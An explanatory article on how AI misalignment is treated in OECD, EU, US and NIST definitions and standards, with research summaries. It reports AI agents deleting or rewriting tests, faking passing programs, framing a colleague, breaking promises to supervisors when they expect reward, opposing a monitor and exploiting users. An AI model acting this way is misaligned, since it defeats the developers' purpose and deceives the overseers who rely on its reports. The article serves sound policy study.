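# How AI misalignment is written into government, military and technical standards

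## What misalignment means and how a standard is written

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or behaves as if it had goals, that differ from those its developers or users intended. (Some writers use "alignment" more broadly, to mean agreement with human values or with the law.) Since about 2019, the concern has moved from research papers into official texts: definitions of AI, risk frameworks, standards that auditors use to certify companies, military rules, statutes, and guidance on reporting incidents.

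A standard has to specify something that an organisation can do and somebody else can check, while a research paper can describe a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure. This difference explains much of how the concept of misalignment changes when it is written into standards.

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and misalignment starts there. They often use reinforcement learning, in which a grader (usually another program) scores the system's attempts and training pushes the system towards whatever scored well. Developers choose how attempts are scored, but they have much less say over what the system learns from the scores.

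### The kinds of misalignment

In specification gaming, or reward hacking, a system scores well on the stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. The usual definition comes from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, who in 2020 described behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses the same wording. The best-known case comes from OpenAI's December 2016 post *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. The company trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and rewarded it for points. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts, the system found it could score more by driving in small circles, picking up bonuses and crashing into other boats, than by finishing the race.

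A better reward would have helped in the boat example, but it does not always help. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that learn the wrong goal from a correct specification because the wrong goal happens to fit everything they met in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the standard example of a game character that receives a reward if and only if it collects a coin. During training, the coin is always at the far end of the level. When the coin is placed elsewhere, the character moves as skilfully as before but runs past it to the end. It had learned to go to the end of the level, and nobody could have distinguished that goal from the intended one by looking at training scores.

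In deceptive alignment, a system behaves well while people train or test it because good behaviour serves some different goal. The idea comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). For example, a purchasing system might come to favour one supplier and work out that its developers would retrain it if they noticed. It would buy even-handedly throughout the trial period, then start sending orders to that supplier once the trial had ended and retraining was no longer likely.

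### Twenty tests

An example shows why more skill does not fix this. A developer asks a coding agent, a language model that edits software on its own, to repair a bug, and gives it one point for each of 20 tests that passes. An honest repair passes 18 tests and is worth 18 points to the developer. The agent could also alter the test files so that every test passes whatever the program does. That would score 20 points but be worth nothing to the developer, because the bug would still be there.

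A weak agent, which looks at few possibilities, finds only the honest repair, which scores 18 and has a real value of 18. A stronger agent finds both options and takes the one that scores higher, which earns 20 but has a real value of 0. The reward is defined the same way in both runs, and nobody has attacked the system or asked it for anything improper. The agent's greater skill alone raised the score the developer sees and eliminated the real value.

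In general, let *S* be the set of options that the agent can find, *R* the score of an option and *V* its real value. The agent picks the option in *S* with the highest *R*. A better search makes *S* larger, so the highest available *R* either rises or stays the same. The *V* of the chosen option rises with *R* as long as the highest-scoring option is also a good one, but it drops when the search first finds an option with a higher *R* and a lower *V*.

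Suppose the developer now locks the test files, so that altering them earns no score. The stronger agent may go back to the honest repair, or find a better one that passes all 20 tests. But it may also write a program that recognises the 20 test inputs and returns the expected answers. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) deliberately left this exploit open in a training environment, and the models that learned to cheat there ended up doing so nearly 100% of the time.

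Agents also do such things when no experimenter has trained them to. In *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 struggled for 15 turns to configure a server and then deleted the test script. On another task, it failed to compile a database program, then wrote its own test file and passed that. On a similar task, the smaller GPT-5 mini read the tests and built a fake version of the program that produced the outputs the tests required.

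### What a flawed reward does to the rest of the behaviour

The worry beyond software quality is that a model that learns to cheat on tests also starts to behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in 2025 that it had seen this effect in its own production training. Outsiders could not inspect that training, so a team at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026).

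The researchers took four models from two families, Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion), and trained them by reinforcement learning on competition programming problems with three loopholes. For example, a program could exit before the tests ran, so that no failure was recorded. In one version, the researchers described the loopholes in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In another, they left the loopholes out of the prompt but first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing them. Control models had the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed. The researchers then ran six evaluations of every model's wider behaviour. In one, the model plays a trading assistant whose programme will expand if one more human manager is found to have broken compliance rules, and the researchers count how often it frames a colleague.

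When the prompt described the loopholes, all four models learned to cheat under most training settings. With documents only, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The worst run in these two versions was of an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters. It framed the colleague in 65% of samples and had an average misalignment rate of 12.8% across all six evaluations. Each evaluation counts equally, so the framing scenario accounts for almost 11 of the 12.8 points. A repeat with a different random seed gave 39% and 10.0%. The larger Olmo model framed the colleague in 25% and 15% of samples, with averages of 6.3% and 5.7%, a statistically significant rise over its control. The rise was less clear for the smaller model because its control had also drifted towards misalignment. GPT-OSS with 120 billion parameters learned to cheat when the prompt described the loopholes, but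 its behaviour hardly changed otherwise.

The cheating was consistent, but the wider damage varied. A flawed reward can spoil behaviour far from the task it was meant for, but how much depends heavily on the model and the situation that brings it out. It also depends on whether the cheating is presented as acceptable. Jose and Stastny used Llama-3.3-70B and 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, and found that misalignment rose only in runs that learned to cheat. They also found that a line in the training prompt describing the cheating as acceptable prevented the rise, although the model cheated just as much. Golechha and colleagues had tried similar prompts without a clear benefit.

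### Four features, and force

Organisations already have rules for software that fails, users who misuse it and attackers who break in. Misalignment differs from these in its source, concealment, resistance and growth. A text that omits one of these four features may still be useful, but it addresses a somewhat different problem.

*Source* means that the fault lies in what the system learned to pursue. Harm can also come from a user who requests malware, an intruder who plants hidden instructions or a model too weak for its job, but the example of the twenty tests requires none of these. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes this fault from a lack of skill. A system that flounders in a new situation has failed in capability, while one that competently advances an unintended goal there has failed in a different way. The remedy for the first failure may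 make the second worse.

*Concealment* means that a model may have the fault and still test well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined models that aim at whatever they believe the grader rewards. Such a model behaves identically to a properly aligned one as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell the two apart, the team trained two copies of a model on different synthetic documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and were given a task they could not finish without it.

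A late checkpoint (a saved intermediate state) of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap that belief alone produced grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. These results show that an honest answer proves little when the model expects a reward for honesty, but the checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so the figures do not describe a product that anyone could use.

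Asking the model about its views is no more reliable. In another arm of their experiment, Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, hoping to protect it against the effects of later cheating. The model expressed this view in interviews and maintained it in hostile debate. After it learned to cheat, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had never seen the documents. The interviews had suggested that its scores would be lower than theirs.

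There is less evidence for *resistance*, the possibility that a system has reason to oppose correction, and the argument for it is more theoretical. For most goals, a system will do worse at achieving its goal if somebody changes that goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* extends this argument to a deceptively aligned system, which might exploit weaknesses in the software it runs on to remove the threat of modification, or manipulate its programmers, since they are part of the threat. (The opposite disposition, to accept correction and shutdown without working against them, is called corrigibility.) Golechha and colleagues tested for resistance in one of their six evaluations by telling the model that a system to monitor it was coming and looking for attempts to stop this. After learning to cheat, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model gave misaligned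 responses in 18% of samples. Because the scenario was contrived and the model was small and open, this result supports only the claim that a system may have reason to oppose correction.

*Growth* means that greater capability makes the problem worse, as in the example of the twenty tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the trained model gamed its specifications more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% on the coding tasks and 43% on the others.

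This feature has the most evidence against it. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters on simulated users, half of whom gave good ratings for harmful or flattering answers. Larger models exploited easily swayed users less when the model acted as a life coach and the prompt stated outright which users those were (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation). But larger models exploited users more when they acted as a general chatbot and had to infer from the writing style who wanted validation (+0.81). In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (December 2026) reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are also among the most capable, were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

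Growth therefore looks like a tendency that holds while the flaw in the reward remains, and developers do fix their rewards. The recent fall in cheating is good news whatever the explanation, but it doesn't show why the models cheat less. A model that had only learned which cheating graders punish would show some of the same improvement.

*Force* concerns the institution rather than the machine. It means what an item in a text (a single requirement, recommended action or listed risk) obliges anyone to do, and who checks. A text's force doesn't depend on how well it describes the machine's behaviour. A framework can describe concealment precisely without obliging anyone to look for it, while a statute with heavy fines may not mention it at all.

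### How a standard comes about

The most formal route is through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two bodies in Geneva whose members are national standards organisations. They now share one set of procedures, which ISO (2026) announced for 5 October 2026 and ISO/IEC (2026) describe in detail.

A national body usually proposes a new standard to a committee. The proposal passes if two thirds of the active members that vote are in favour and at least four or five of them (depending on the committee's size) name experts to do the work. Those experts form or join a working group and write a working draft. When they agree on it, the draft goes to all national bodies in the committee for comment, for eight weeks by default and sixteen at most. An enquiry draft, a final draft and publication follow. The committee seeks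 consensus throughout, which under ISO/IEC rules depends on resolving substantial objections but does not require unanimity. This gives any well-organised objector considerable influence over wording, and claims about misalignment are easy to object to when experts still disagree on them.

Government agencies often work more openly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes drafts and takes comments from anyone. *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024), from MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, is a typical submission.

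The office that runs the process automatically cancels an ISO or IEC project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. The literature on emergent misalignment, which began in 2025, is less than three years old. For technology that is not yet mature, committees can open a preliminary work item without target dates, but that also lapses if it has not become a proper proposal within 24 months.

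The choice of verb determines how binding each provision in a standard is. Under the drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2021), "shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation has to meet if it claims to conform. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the drafters consider particularly suitable but that an organisation can ignore and still conform. "May" gives permission. Drafters are not to use "must" for requirements, to avoid confusion with obligations from outside the document, such as a country's laws.

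Even a "shall" in a standard binds only those who have chosen to follow the standard. According to the rules, a standard "does not in itself impose any obligation upon anyone to follow it". An obligation arises when a law refers to the standard or a customer writes it into a contract, so a voluntary standard can gain a great deal of force without any change to its text.

### Owner, evidence and pass condition

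The drafting rule that matters most for misalignment is that ISO and IEC allow only objectively verifiable requirements. They rule out phrases like "sufficiently strong". They also forbid drafters to specify a product's reliability if no known test can confirm it in a reasonably short time, even if the manufacturer guarantees it.

In practice, a checkable item needs an owner (someone who has to do it), evidence (something to show the checker) and a pass condition (a line between enough and not enough). For the rule "The agent shall not change any file in the test directory", the owner is the head of the software team, the evidence is the version-control log, and the pass condition is zero changed files. An auditor who knows nothing about machine learning could check it in an afternoon. The rule would prevent one exploit in the example above, changing the tests, but not the other, writing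 a program that recognises the test inputs. A broader rule, "The agent shall pursue the outcome that its developer intended", would cover both exploits and any that nobody has thought of yet, but no auditor could apply it.

Responsibility for misalignment is hard to assign because the fault arises when the developer trains the model, while many of the organisations that adopt standards only buy or license the finished model. For example, a hospital that uses a language model for its paperwork cannot inspect the reward used to train it.

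Getting evidence is harder. The method of Højmark and colleagues needs two specially trained copies of the model, which requires access to its weights or the developer's cooperation. An easier alternative is to state the grader's preference in the prompt and see how the model responds, but the same team found that some models recognised this as a test and chose the answer that would look good. OpenAI researchers have found it difficult, in some scenarios late in training, even to tell whether a model thought it was in an alignment evaluation.

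Whoever writes the standard then has to set a threshold for passing. A 78-point gap between a model's behaviour under two different beliefs about its grader would presumably fail. There is no agreed figure, so it is unclear whether a 16-point gap should pass. An average can also hide a high rate of one kind of misbehaviour. In the British experiment, the model that framed its colleague in 65% of samples would have passed a 15% limit on the overall misalignment rate.

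A committee with a deadline and a rule that requirements must be verifiable can still write "should" instead of "shall", or move the subject into a technical report, which contains no requirements. It can also write a requirement about something related that an auditor can check, such as the files in the test directory.

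## The definition of an AI system: who sets the objectives

Many AI rules and standards borrow their definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD's AI Principles, adopted on 22 May 2019, were the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and they described an AI system as working for "human-defined objectives". In November 2023 the member countries replaced that phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives". The change matters here because misalignment begins with an objective that nobody chose.

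### The two wordings

| 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|
| "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
| no mention of input | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
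| "varying levels of autonomy" | "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The OECD explained each change in a 2023 article. Some changes only clarify the wording. The OECD added "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, and it replaced "real" with "physical" because a virtual environment is also real, in that it accepts actions from the system and returns inputs to it.

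Inference usually means what a finished system does when it turns an input into an output, such as a label for a photograph. In its March 2024 explanatory memorandum on the new text, the OECD (2024) clarified that "infers how to generate outputs" also refers to the build phase, when developers derive a model from data. The definition therefore covers training, which is the source of unintended objectives.

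"Adaptiveness" refers to systems that keep changing after release, such as a speech recogniser that adjusts to its owner's voice. The OECD's *What is AI?*, an article on the memorandum's main points, notes that later adaptation can invalidate an assurance given at release, so anyone certifying such a system would need an assurance that holds for every future version under every possible course of future data. The article suggests building automated tests into the adaptation process, for instance to prevent a system certified as fair from becoming biased. Such tests would help more with a system that drifts than with one that behaves well only when tested, since the second fault can be present at release even if the system never changes again.

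### Why "human-defined" went

The OECD's 2023 article justifies the change by citing a "scientific consensus" that objectives can be explicit or implicit. Objectives are explicit when a developer programs them directly, and implicit when they underlie a set of rules or when the system "is capable of learning new objectives". One of the article's examples is a self-driving car that follows traffic rules without representing their purpose of protecting lives. Another is ChatGPT, which acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer the training.

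The memorandum has four categories, which can overlap:

- explicit and human-defined objectives, which a developer encodes in the system, for example as a function to maximise;
- objectives implicit in rules, as with a car that has a rule to stop at red lights;
- objectives implicit in training data, as with a language model trained to imitate people;
- objectives not fully known in advance, as with a recommender system that gradually learns a user's preferences.

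The memorandum comes close to the technical concern when it concedes, of training data, that the human engineer "may not know what objectives are implicit in the data".

But an implicit objective can still be intended, because "implicit" means only that nobody has written it into the system. The car's designer intends it to avoid accidents. A purchasing system that has secretly come to favour one supplier also has an implicit objective, though nobody intended it. The revised definition treats the two alike because it separates objectives by whether they are stated, while misalignment depends on whether they are intended.

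The memorandum also classifies reinforcement learning systems and game-playing systems as having explicit, human-defined objectives. These include the textbook cases of systems pursuing the wrong goal. The game character that ran past the coin, for example, was trained with an explicit and correct reward. The memorandum's category describes that reward but not what the trained system went on to pursue, and researchers who study goal misgeneralisation are concerned with the difference between the two. The memorandum allows its categories to overlap, which lessens the problem, but a reader who relied on the list would look for unintended objectives in language models and overlook them in the systems where researchers first demonstrated them.

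Misalignment was not among the stated reasons for the change. The OECD's 2023 article mentions technical accuracy, the arrival of generative AI, and a wish to make the definition consistent with rules then under discussion in the European Union and Japan. Neither of the two articles discusses systems that pursue harmful or unwanted objectives. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* interprets the removal of "human-defined" as recognition that systems can learn new objectives. That interpretation is fair, but a newly learned objective can be harmless.

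There is some circumstantial evidence of a connection. The Living Library, a website that collects writing on governance, credits the 2023 article to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about machines that pursue badly specified objectives. Another catalogue lists the same article, OECD (2023), under Karine Perset, so he was probably not its only author. The memorandum's fourth category, systems that learn what people want by interacting with them, resembles Russell's own proposal for safer AI. But neither article names the country or expert that asked for the change, and both carry a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own. Russell helped to explain the new wording, but this doesn't establish that he argued for it or that the governments that approved it shared his worries.

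### The coding agent under both definitions

The 2019 wording can cover the kind of specification gaming in the example of the twenty tests. When the coding agent alters the test files to collect all 20 points, it is pursuing a human-defined objective, in this case a scoring rule that the human defined badly.

Suppose the developer then uses the trained agent on a different project, where nobody awards points, and it still rewrites any test that fails. It has learned to produce clean test reports. The developer never defined that objective, and the scoring rule that produced it no longer applies. The 2019 wording has no term for what the agent is pursuing, so one can only call its behaviour a malfunction, as if it had tried to repair the program and failed. Under the 2023 wording, a clean report is an implicit objective, and one can ask whether it is the right one.

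The older definition can still cover misaligned systems, because it includes any machine-based system that *can* produce predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. The agent can do that, and most of the time it probably does. A developer would struggle to persuade a court that the agent stopped being an AI system when it tampered with the tests. The phrase "human-defined" therefore barely narrows a law's coverage, but it removes the vocabulary for distinguishing a system's objective from its developer's stated purpose and encourages readers to assume that the two are the same.

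One argument for keeping the older phrase is that if a definition allows for objectives that no human set, a company might try to blame the machine for the harm it does. The memorandum addresses this concern by stating that the setting of objectives "can always be traced back to a human" who started the development process, even when the objectives are implicit. *What is AI?* adds that the definition leaves out liability on purpose, and that responsibility ultimately rests with humans.

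This seems the right way to divide the question. The developer of the coding agent started the training and should answer for it, but did not choose the objective that the training produced. The memorandum acknowledges that some systems develop "implicit sub-objectives" and set objectives for other systems. In theory, resistance to correction would arise as a sub-objective of this kind, though the memorandum doesn't draw that conclusion.

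### Which texts took which version

Five other texts copied or adapted these phrases. Congress copied the 2019 phrase into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The notes in CustomsMobile's copy of the US Code date the Act to 1 January 2021. Its definition, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, adds that AI systems perceive environments, abstract those perceptions into models and use the models to formulate options. ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology, applied the same phrase to an "engineered system" in 2022. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted the OECD and ISO/IEC definitions for its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The European Union's AI Act followed in 2024, and the US order on "super intelligence" in 2026.

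| Text | Date | Whose or what objectives |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019 | "human-defined objectives" |
| US statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | January 2021 | "human-defined objectives" |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | July 2022 | "human-defined objectives" |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | "a given set of objectives" |
| OECD AI Principles, revised | November 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
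| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | June 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| US order on "super intelligence" | September 2026 | "human-defined objectives", by reference to the statute |

NIST adapted its definition from two others that both described objectives as "human-defined", but it dropped the adjective, ten months before the OECD did. Its definition doesn't say who gives the system its objectives, so it allows for learned objectives without mentioning them.

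The EU's legislators had started from the OECD's 2019 definition. Digital Watch reported in advance that they expected to adopt the new one, and they did so almost word for word. Recital 12 of the Act, part of the explanatory preamble, goes further than the OECD by adding that a system's objectives "may be different from the intended purpose" in a specific context. Read alone, this could pass for a definition of misalignment. It also describes more ordinary cases, such as a model built to answer questions accurately being used in a product that a company intends for its personnel office. The recital covers both situations without treating either as a fault.

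The United States is a member of the OECD, but its statute still uses the older phrase from the OECD's 2019 definition. A presidential order on AI policy, printed in the Federal Register (2025) more than a year after the OECD revised that definition, takes its definition of AI from the statute.

### "Super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump proposed the name at the United Nations and then asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order cites no other consultation. The complaint about the old name was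 that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and it did not concern objectives.

The executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence" (SI) did not change the underlying definition. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that SI has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in the existing statute, so SI is also defined as working for human-defined objectives. This is odd because, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*, the phrase was already a term of art. Researchers had used it for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, and many of them doubted that people could reliably set such a system's objectives. Within weeks, US officials were also issuing guidance on significant actions that AI agents take without instruction.

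A bill introduced six days before the order uses nearly the same term with a different meaning. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill, from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. This definition depends on a system's abilities rather than its objectives, so it could cover a perfectly obedient system. It avoids the difficulty of proving what a system's objectives are, but it excludes misaligned agents of modest ability, including those that tamper with tests today.

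The order gives Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, 60 days to propose legislation that defines SI, including any changes to the statutory definition of AI. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) puts the deadline at 28 November 2026. No proposal was publicly known by 5 December, but one may exist, because the order requires Kratsios to send it to the President, not to publish it. Until Congress changes the statute, its definition of AI will still refer to human-defined objectives.

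We can only guess what Kratsios would propose. In its alert, Wiley expects him to build on his 23 September speech to the UN Security Council, which dealt with economic growth, scientific discovery, model testing, cybersecurity and the risk that new international bodies would hold back innovation. The firm also warns that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programmes. Agencies are already adopting the new name. NIST has announced that it is updating its communications, and the Department of Energy's *Super Intelligence* (2024) is an older topic page with a new title. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, sees a terminology challenge for governance programmes, with the legal definitions unchanged for now.

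### How much a definition can do

A definition matters mainly because it settles which systems a law's duties apply to. The revision has some practical value here because, under the older phrase, a company could argue that the law did not apply to its language model, since the model picked up its objectives from data and no human defined them. That argument is weak, for the reasons given above, but the phrase "explicit or implicit" removes it entirely.

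Apart from their effect on scope, the words "explicit or implicit" oblige nobody to do anything. No definition in the table requires a developer to find out what objectives a system has learned or to compare them with the intended ones. The definitions don't assign responsibility for such a check, specify the evidence it needs or set a pass condition. An auditor could replace "explicit or implicit" with "human-defined" in any of these texts and still check the same documents in the same way.

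The definition itself can't reasonably be expected to mention misalignment, because it has to cover well-behaved systems as well as faulty ones. It can, however, supply terms for a later requirement. For example, a committee could write, "The provider shall record the objectives for which it trained the system and report evidence that the system pursues others." This would make the provider responsible and specify the evidence it must produce, although the committee would still have to settle what counts as pursuing another objective. "Others" has a clear meaning under the 2023 definition, but under the 2019 definition a provider could reply that an AI system has no other objectives. If Kratsios proposes the OECD's newer phrase, providers will no longer be able to give that reply under US law, but developers will have no new duty until Congress writes one.

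## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile

The US definition of an AI system that refers only to "a given set of objectives" comes from the opening pages of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The framework is a voluntary guide to managing risk for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. Congress asked for it in the same 2020 Act that put "human-defined objectives" into US law. NIST wrote it after a request for information, three workshops and two public drafts.

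In July 2024 NIST added a companion document, called a profile, for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code and the like). The draft profile listed misalignment among the risks, but NIST dropped it from the list in the final version.

### Four functions and seven characteristics

The framework divides risk management into four functions:

- *Govern* covers an organisation's policies, roles and culture.
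- *Map* means working out what a system is for, where people will use it and what could go wrong.
- *Measure* means testing for those risks and tracking them.
- *Manage* means deciding which risks to treat first, and treating them.

The functions break down into 72 numbered outcomes called subcategories. Under Measure 2.6, for instance, an organisation regularly evaluates its system for safety risks. NIST says the actions "do not constitute a checklist", and organisations may pick the ones that suit them.

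The framework also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, transparency and accountability, explainability and interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness, with harmful bias kept under control. NIST treats the first as the base for the others. It takes its definition of validation from an ISO quality standard, which calls for objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. The other six characteristics therefore rest on how well a system serves its declared use.

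The framework defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. NIST sets no scale for either and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. The exception is when "catastrophic risks are present", or severe harm is imminent or already happening. The organisation should then safely stop developing and using the system until it can control the risks.

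### Where misalignment could fit

None of the 72 subcategories mentions misalignment, but a team already worried about it could address it under some of them. The best fit is Manage 1.1, which calls for a decision on whether a system "achieves its intended purposes and stated objectives". A team that checked both the purposes and the objectives would catch the coding agent in the example of the twenty tests.

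The other features of misalignment have looser counterparts.

| Feature | Nearest place in the 2023 framework | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Manage 1.1: does the system achieve its purposes and objectives? | the possibility that training produced a different objective |
| Concealment | Measure 2.3: test under conditions similar to real use | a system that behaves differently because it is under test |
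| Resistance | Manage 2.4: be able to deactivate a system that departs from its intended use | a system with a reason to prevent this |
| Growth | Measure 3.1: track unanticipated and emergent risks | any link between the risk and the system's capability |

NIST comes close to describing concealment in two remarks about measurement. It says that some risks "may be latent" early on and increase later, and that people can game or oversimplify measurements. In an appendix on how AI differs from ordinary software, NIST also notes that it is hard to predict how large pre-trained models will fail and to detect side effects "beyond statistical measures". These remarks describe the symptoms fairly well but don't suggest that a learned objective might cause them.

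Another appendix makes designers responsible for creating a system's objectives. None of the roles it describes includes finding out what objective a system actually learned, although the definition at the front of the framework allows for objectives that nobody chose. A team that had never heard of misalignment could work through all 72 subcategories in good faith and never look for it. A list of named risks would have prompted the team to look, but NIST left such lists to the profiles.

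### MIRI's comment on the April draft

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required NIST to write a companion to the framework for generative AI. NIST published a draft for comment in April 2024. One of the draft's risk categories, "Human-AI Configuration", covered how people and AI systems work together and included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals".

In its comment of 1 June 2024, MIRI quoted that phrase and objected to its placement under "Human-AI Configuration". MIRI argued that misalignment needs its own measurements and precautions, and can arise without any person interacting with the system. It proposed splitting the category. "Human-AI Configuration" would keep the human reactions: distrust of algorithms, excessive deference to them, over-reliance, treating a system as if it were a person, and emotional entanglement with it. A new category, "Misalignment",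 would cover unwanted goal-directed behaviour, badly specified goals, deception, manipulation and power-seeking.

All four features appear in the submission. MIRI attributed the problem to people's inability to steer AI systems precisely, and explicitly not to a lack of capability. On concealment, it wanted developers to check whether a system "can evade or manipulate evaluations themselves". Its examples of resistance included systems that sabotage security software to reduce oversight or secretly copy themselves elsewhere. It expected all of this to become more likely as systems became more capable.

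A cautious drafter would notice weaknesses in the submission. MIRI defined misalignment as a failure to align with "human values, intentions, or expectations", which covers nearly every defect, even a chatbot getting a date wrong. It also conceded that the systems of 2024 lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment seriously dangerous, and that the risks "may seem speculative". Its one example from systems then in use was sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear.

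Besides the new category, MIRI proposed five glossary entries, including "misalignment" and "goal mis-specification", and made two dozen suggestions across the four functions. Some suited a standard better than others. One would have asked developers of a system capable of large-scale harm to make a case that should "guarantee" it will cause none, a condition nobody could meet. Others, such as a regular review of safeguards, were within the ability of any compliance department.

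### What the July profile kept

The final version, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, appeared on 26 July 2024 with twelve risks:

1. information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
2. confabulation (false content that a system states with confidence)
3. dangerous, violent or hateful content
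4. data privacy
5. environmental impacts
6. harmful bias or homogenisation
7. human-AI configuration
8. information integrity
9. information security
10. intellectual property
11. obscene, degrading or abusive content
12. value chain and component integration (problems with third-party data, models and software)

"Human-AI Configuration" now covers only the five human reactions that MIRI had proposed to leave there. NIST removed misalignment from that category, as MIRI wanted, but did not create the new category MIRI had proposed for it, so on this point MIRI got less than the draft had offered. Nothing in the profile shows whether NIST made the cut in response to MIRI.

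In a footnote, NIST suggests that the risks could be grouped into malfunctions of the model, misuse by humans and effects on society. It places "Human-AI Configuration" under misuse by humans. That is odd even for what remained in the category, because a doctor who trusts a chatbot's summary too readily is not really misusing it. The word "misalignment" still appears in an appendix, where NIST writes that acceptable-use policies can reduce "misalignment between systems and users", meaning a poor match between a product and the people who use it.

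NIST placed deception under confabulation in its generative AI profile. It mentions that a language model could falsely claim to be human, and explains confabulation as a natural result of predicting the next word from statistical patterns. That explanation fits an invented legal citation, but not a coding agent that alters the tests and then reports a successful repair. Training rewarded the agent's false report, so better prediction would not correct it.

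Most of the profile consists of tables of suggested actions, and here MIRI had more success. Five of the actions follow its proposals closely.

| Subject | MIRI proposed | NIST published |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivation | protocols to ensure it is possible when necessary, "even in the face of strong incentives to the contrary" | the same, without the incentives |
| New domains | a warning when a system enters one, for instance by gaining new information or capabilities | the same, without the example |
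| Safeguards in novel circumstances | regular review, including why the system first seemed safe | the same wording |
| Circumvention | evaluate the system for "its ability to circumvent security and safety measures" | evaluate its "vulnerabilities to possible circumvention of safety measures" |
| Continued protection | verify that security and safety measures still work | verify that security measures still work |

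NIST doesn't credit MIRI for any of these, but the item on reviewing safeguards matches across two full sentences, so coincidence is unlikely. NIST's edits mostly shorten the text, but the edit to the item on circumvention also changes who does the circumventing. A tester following MIRI's version would give the coding agent a task with locked test files and see whether it gets round the lock. Most testers following NIST's version would try to talk the agent out of its restrictions with cleverly worded prompts, and an agent could resist every such prompt and still rewrite the tests. NIST's wording does not strictly exclude circumvention by the system itself, but NIST labels the action with two risks, CBRN and information security, that both lead readers to think of attackers and malicious users.

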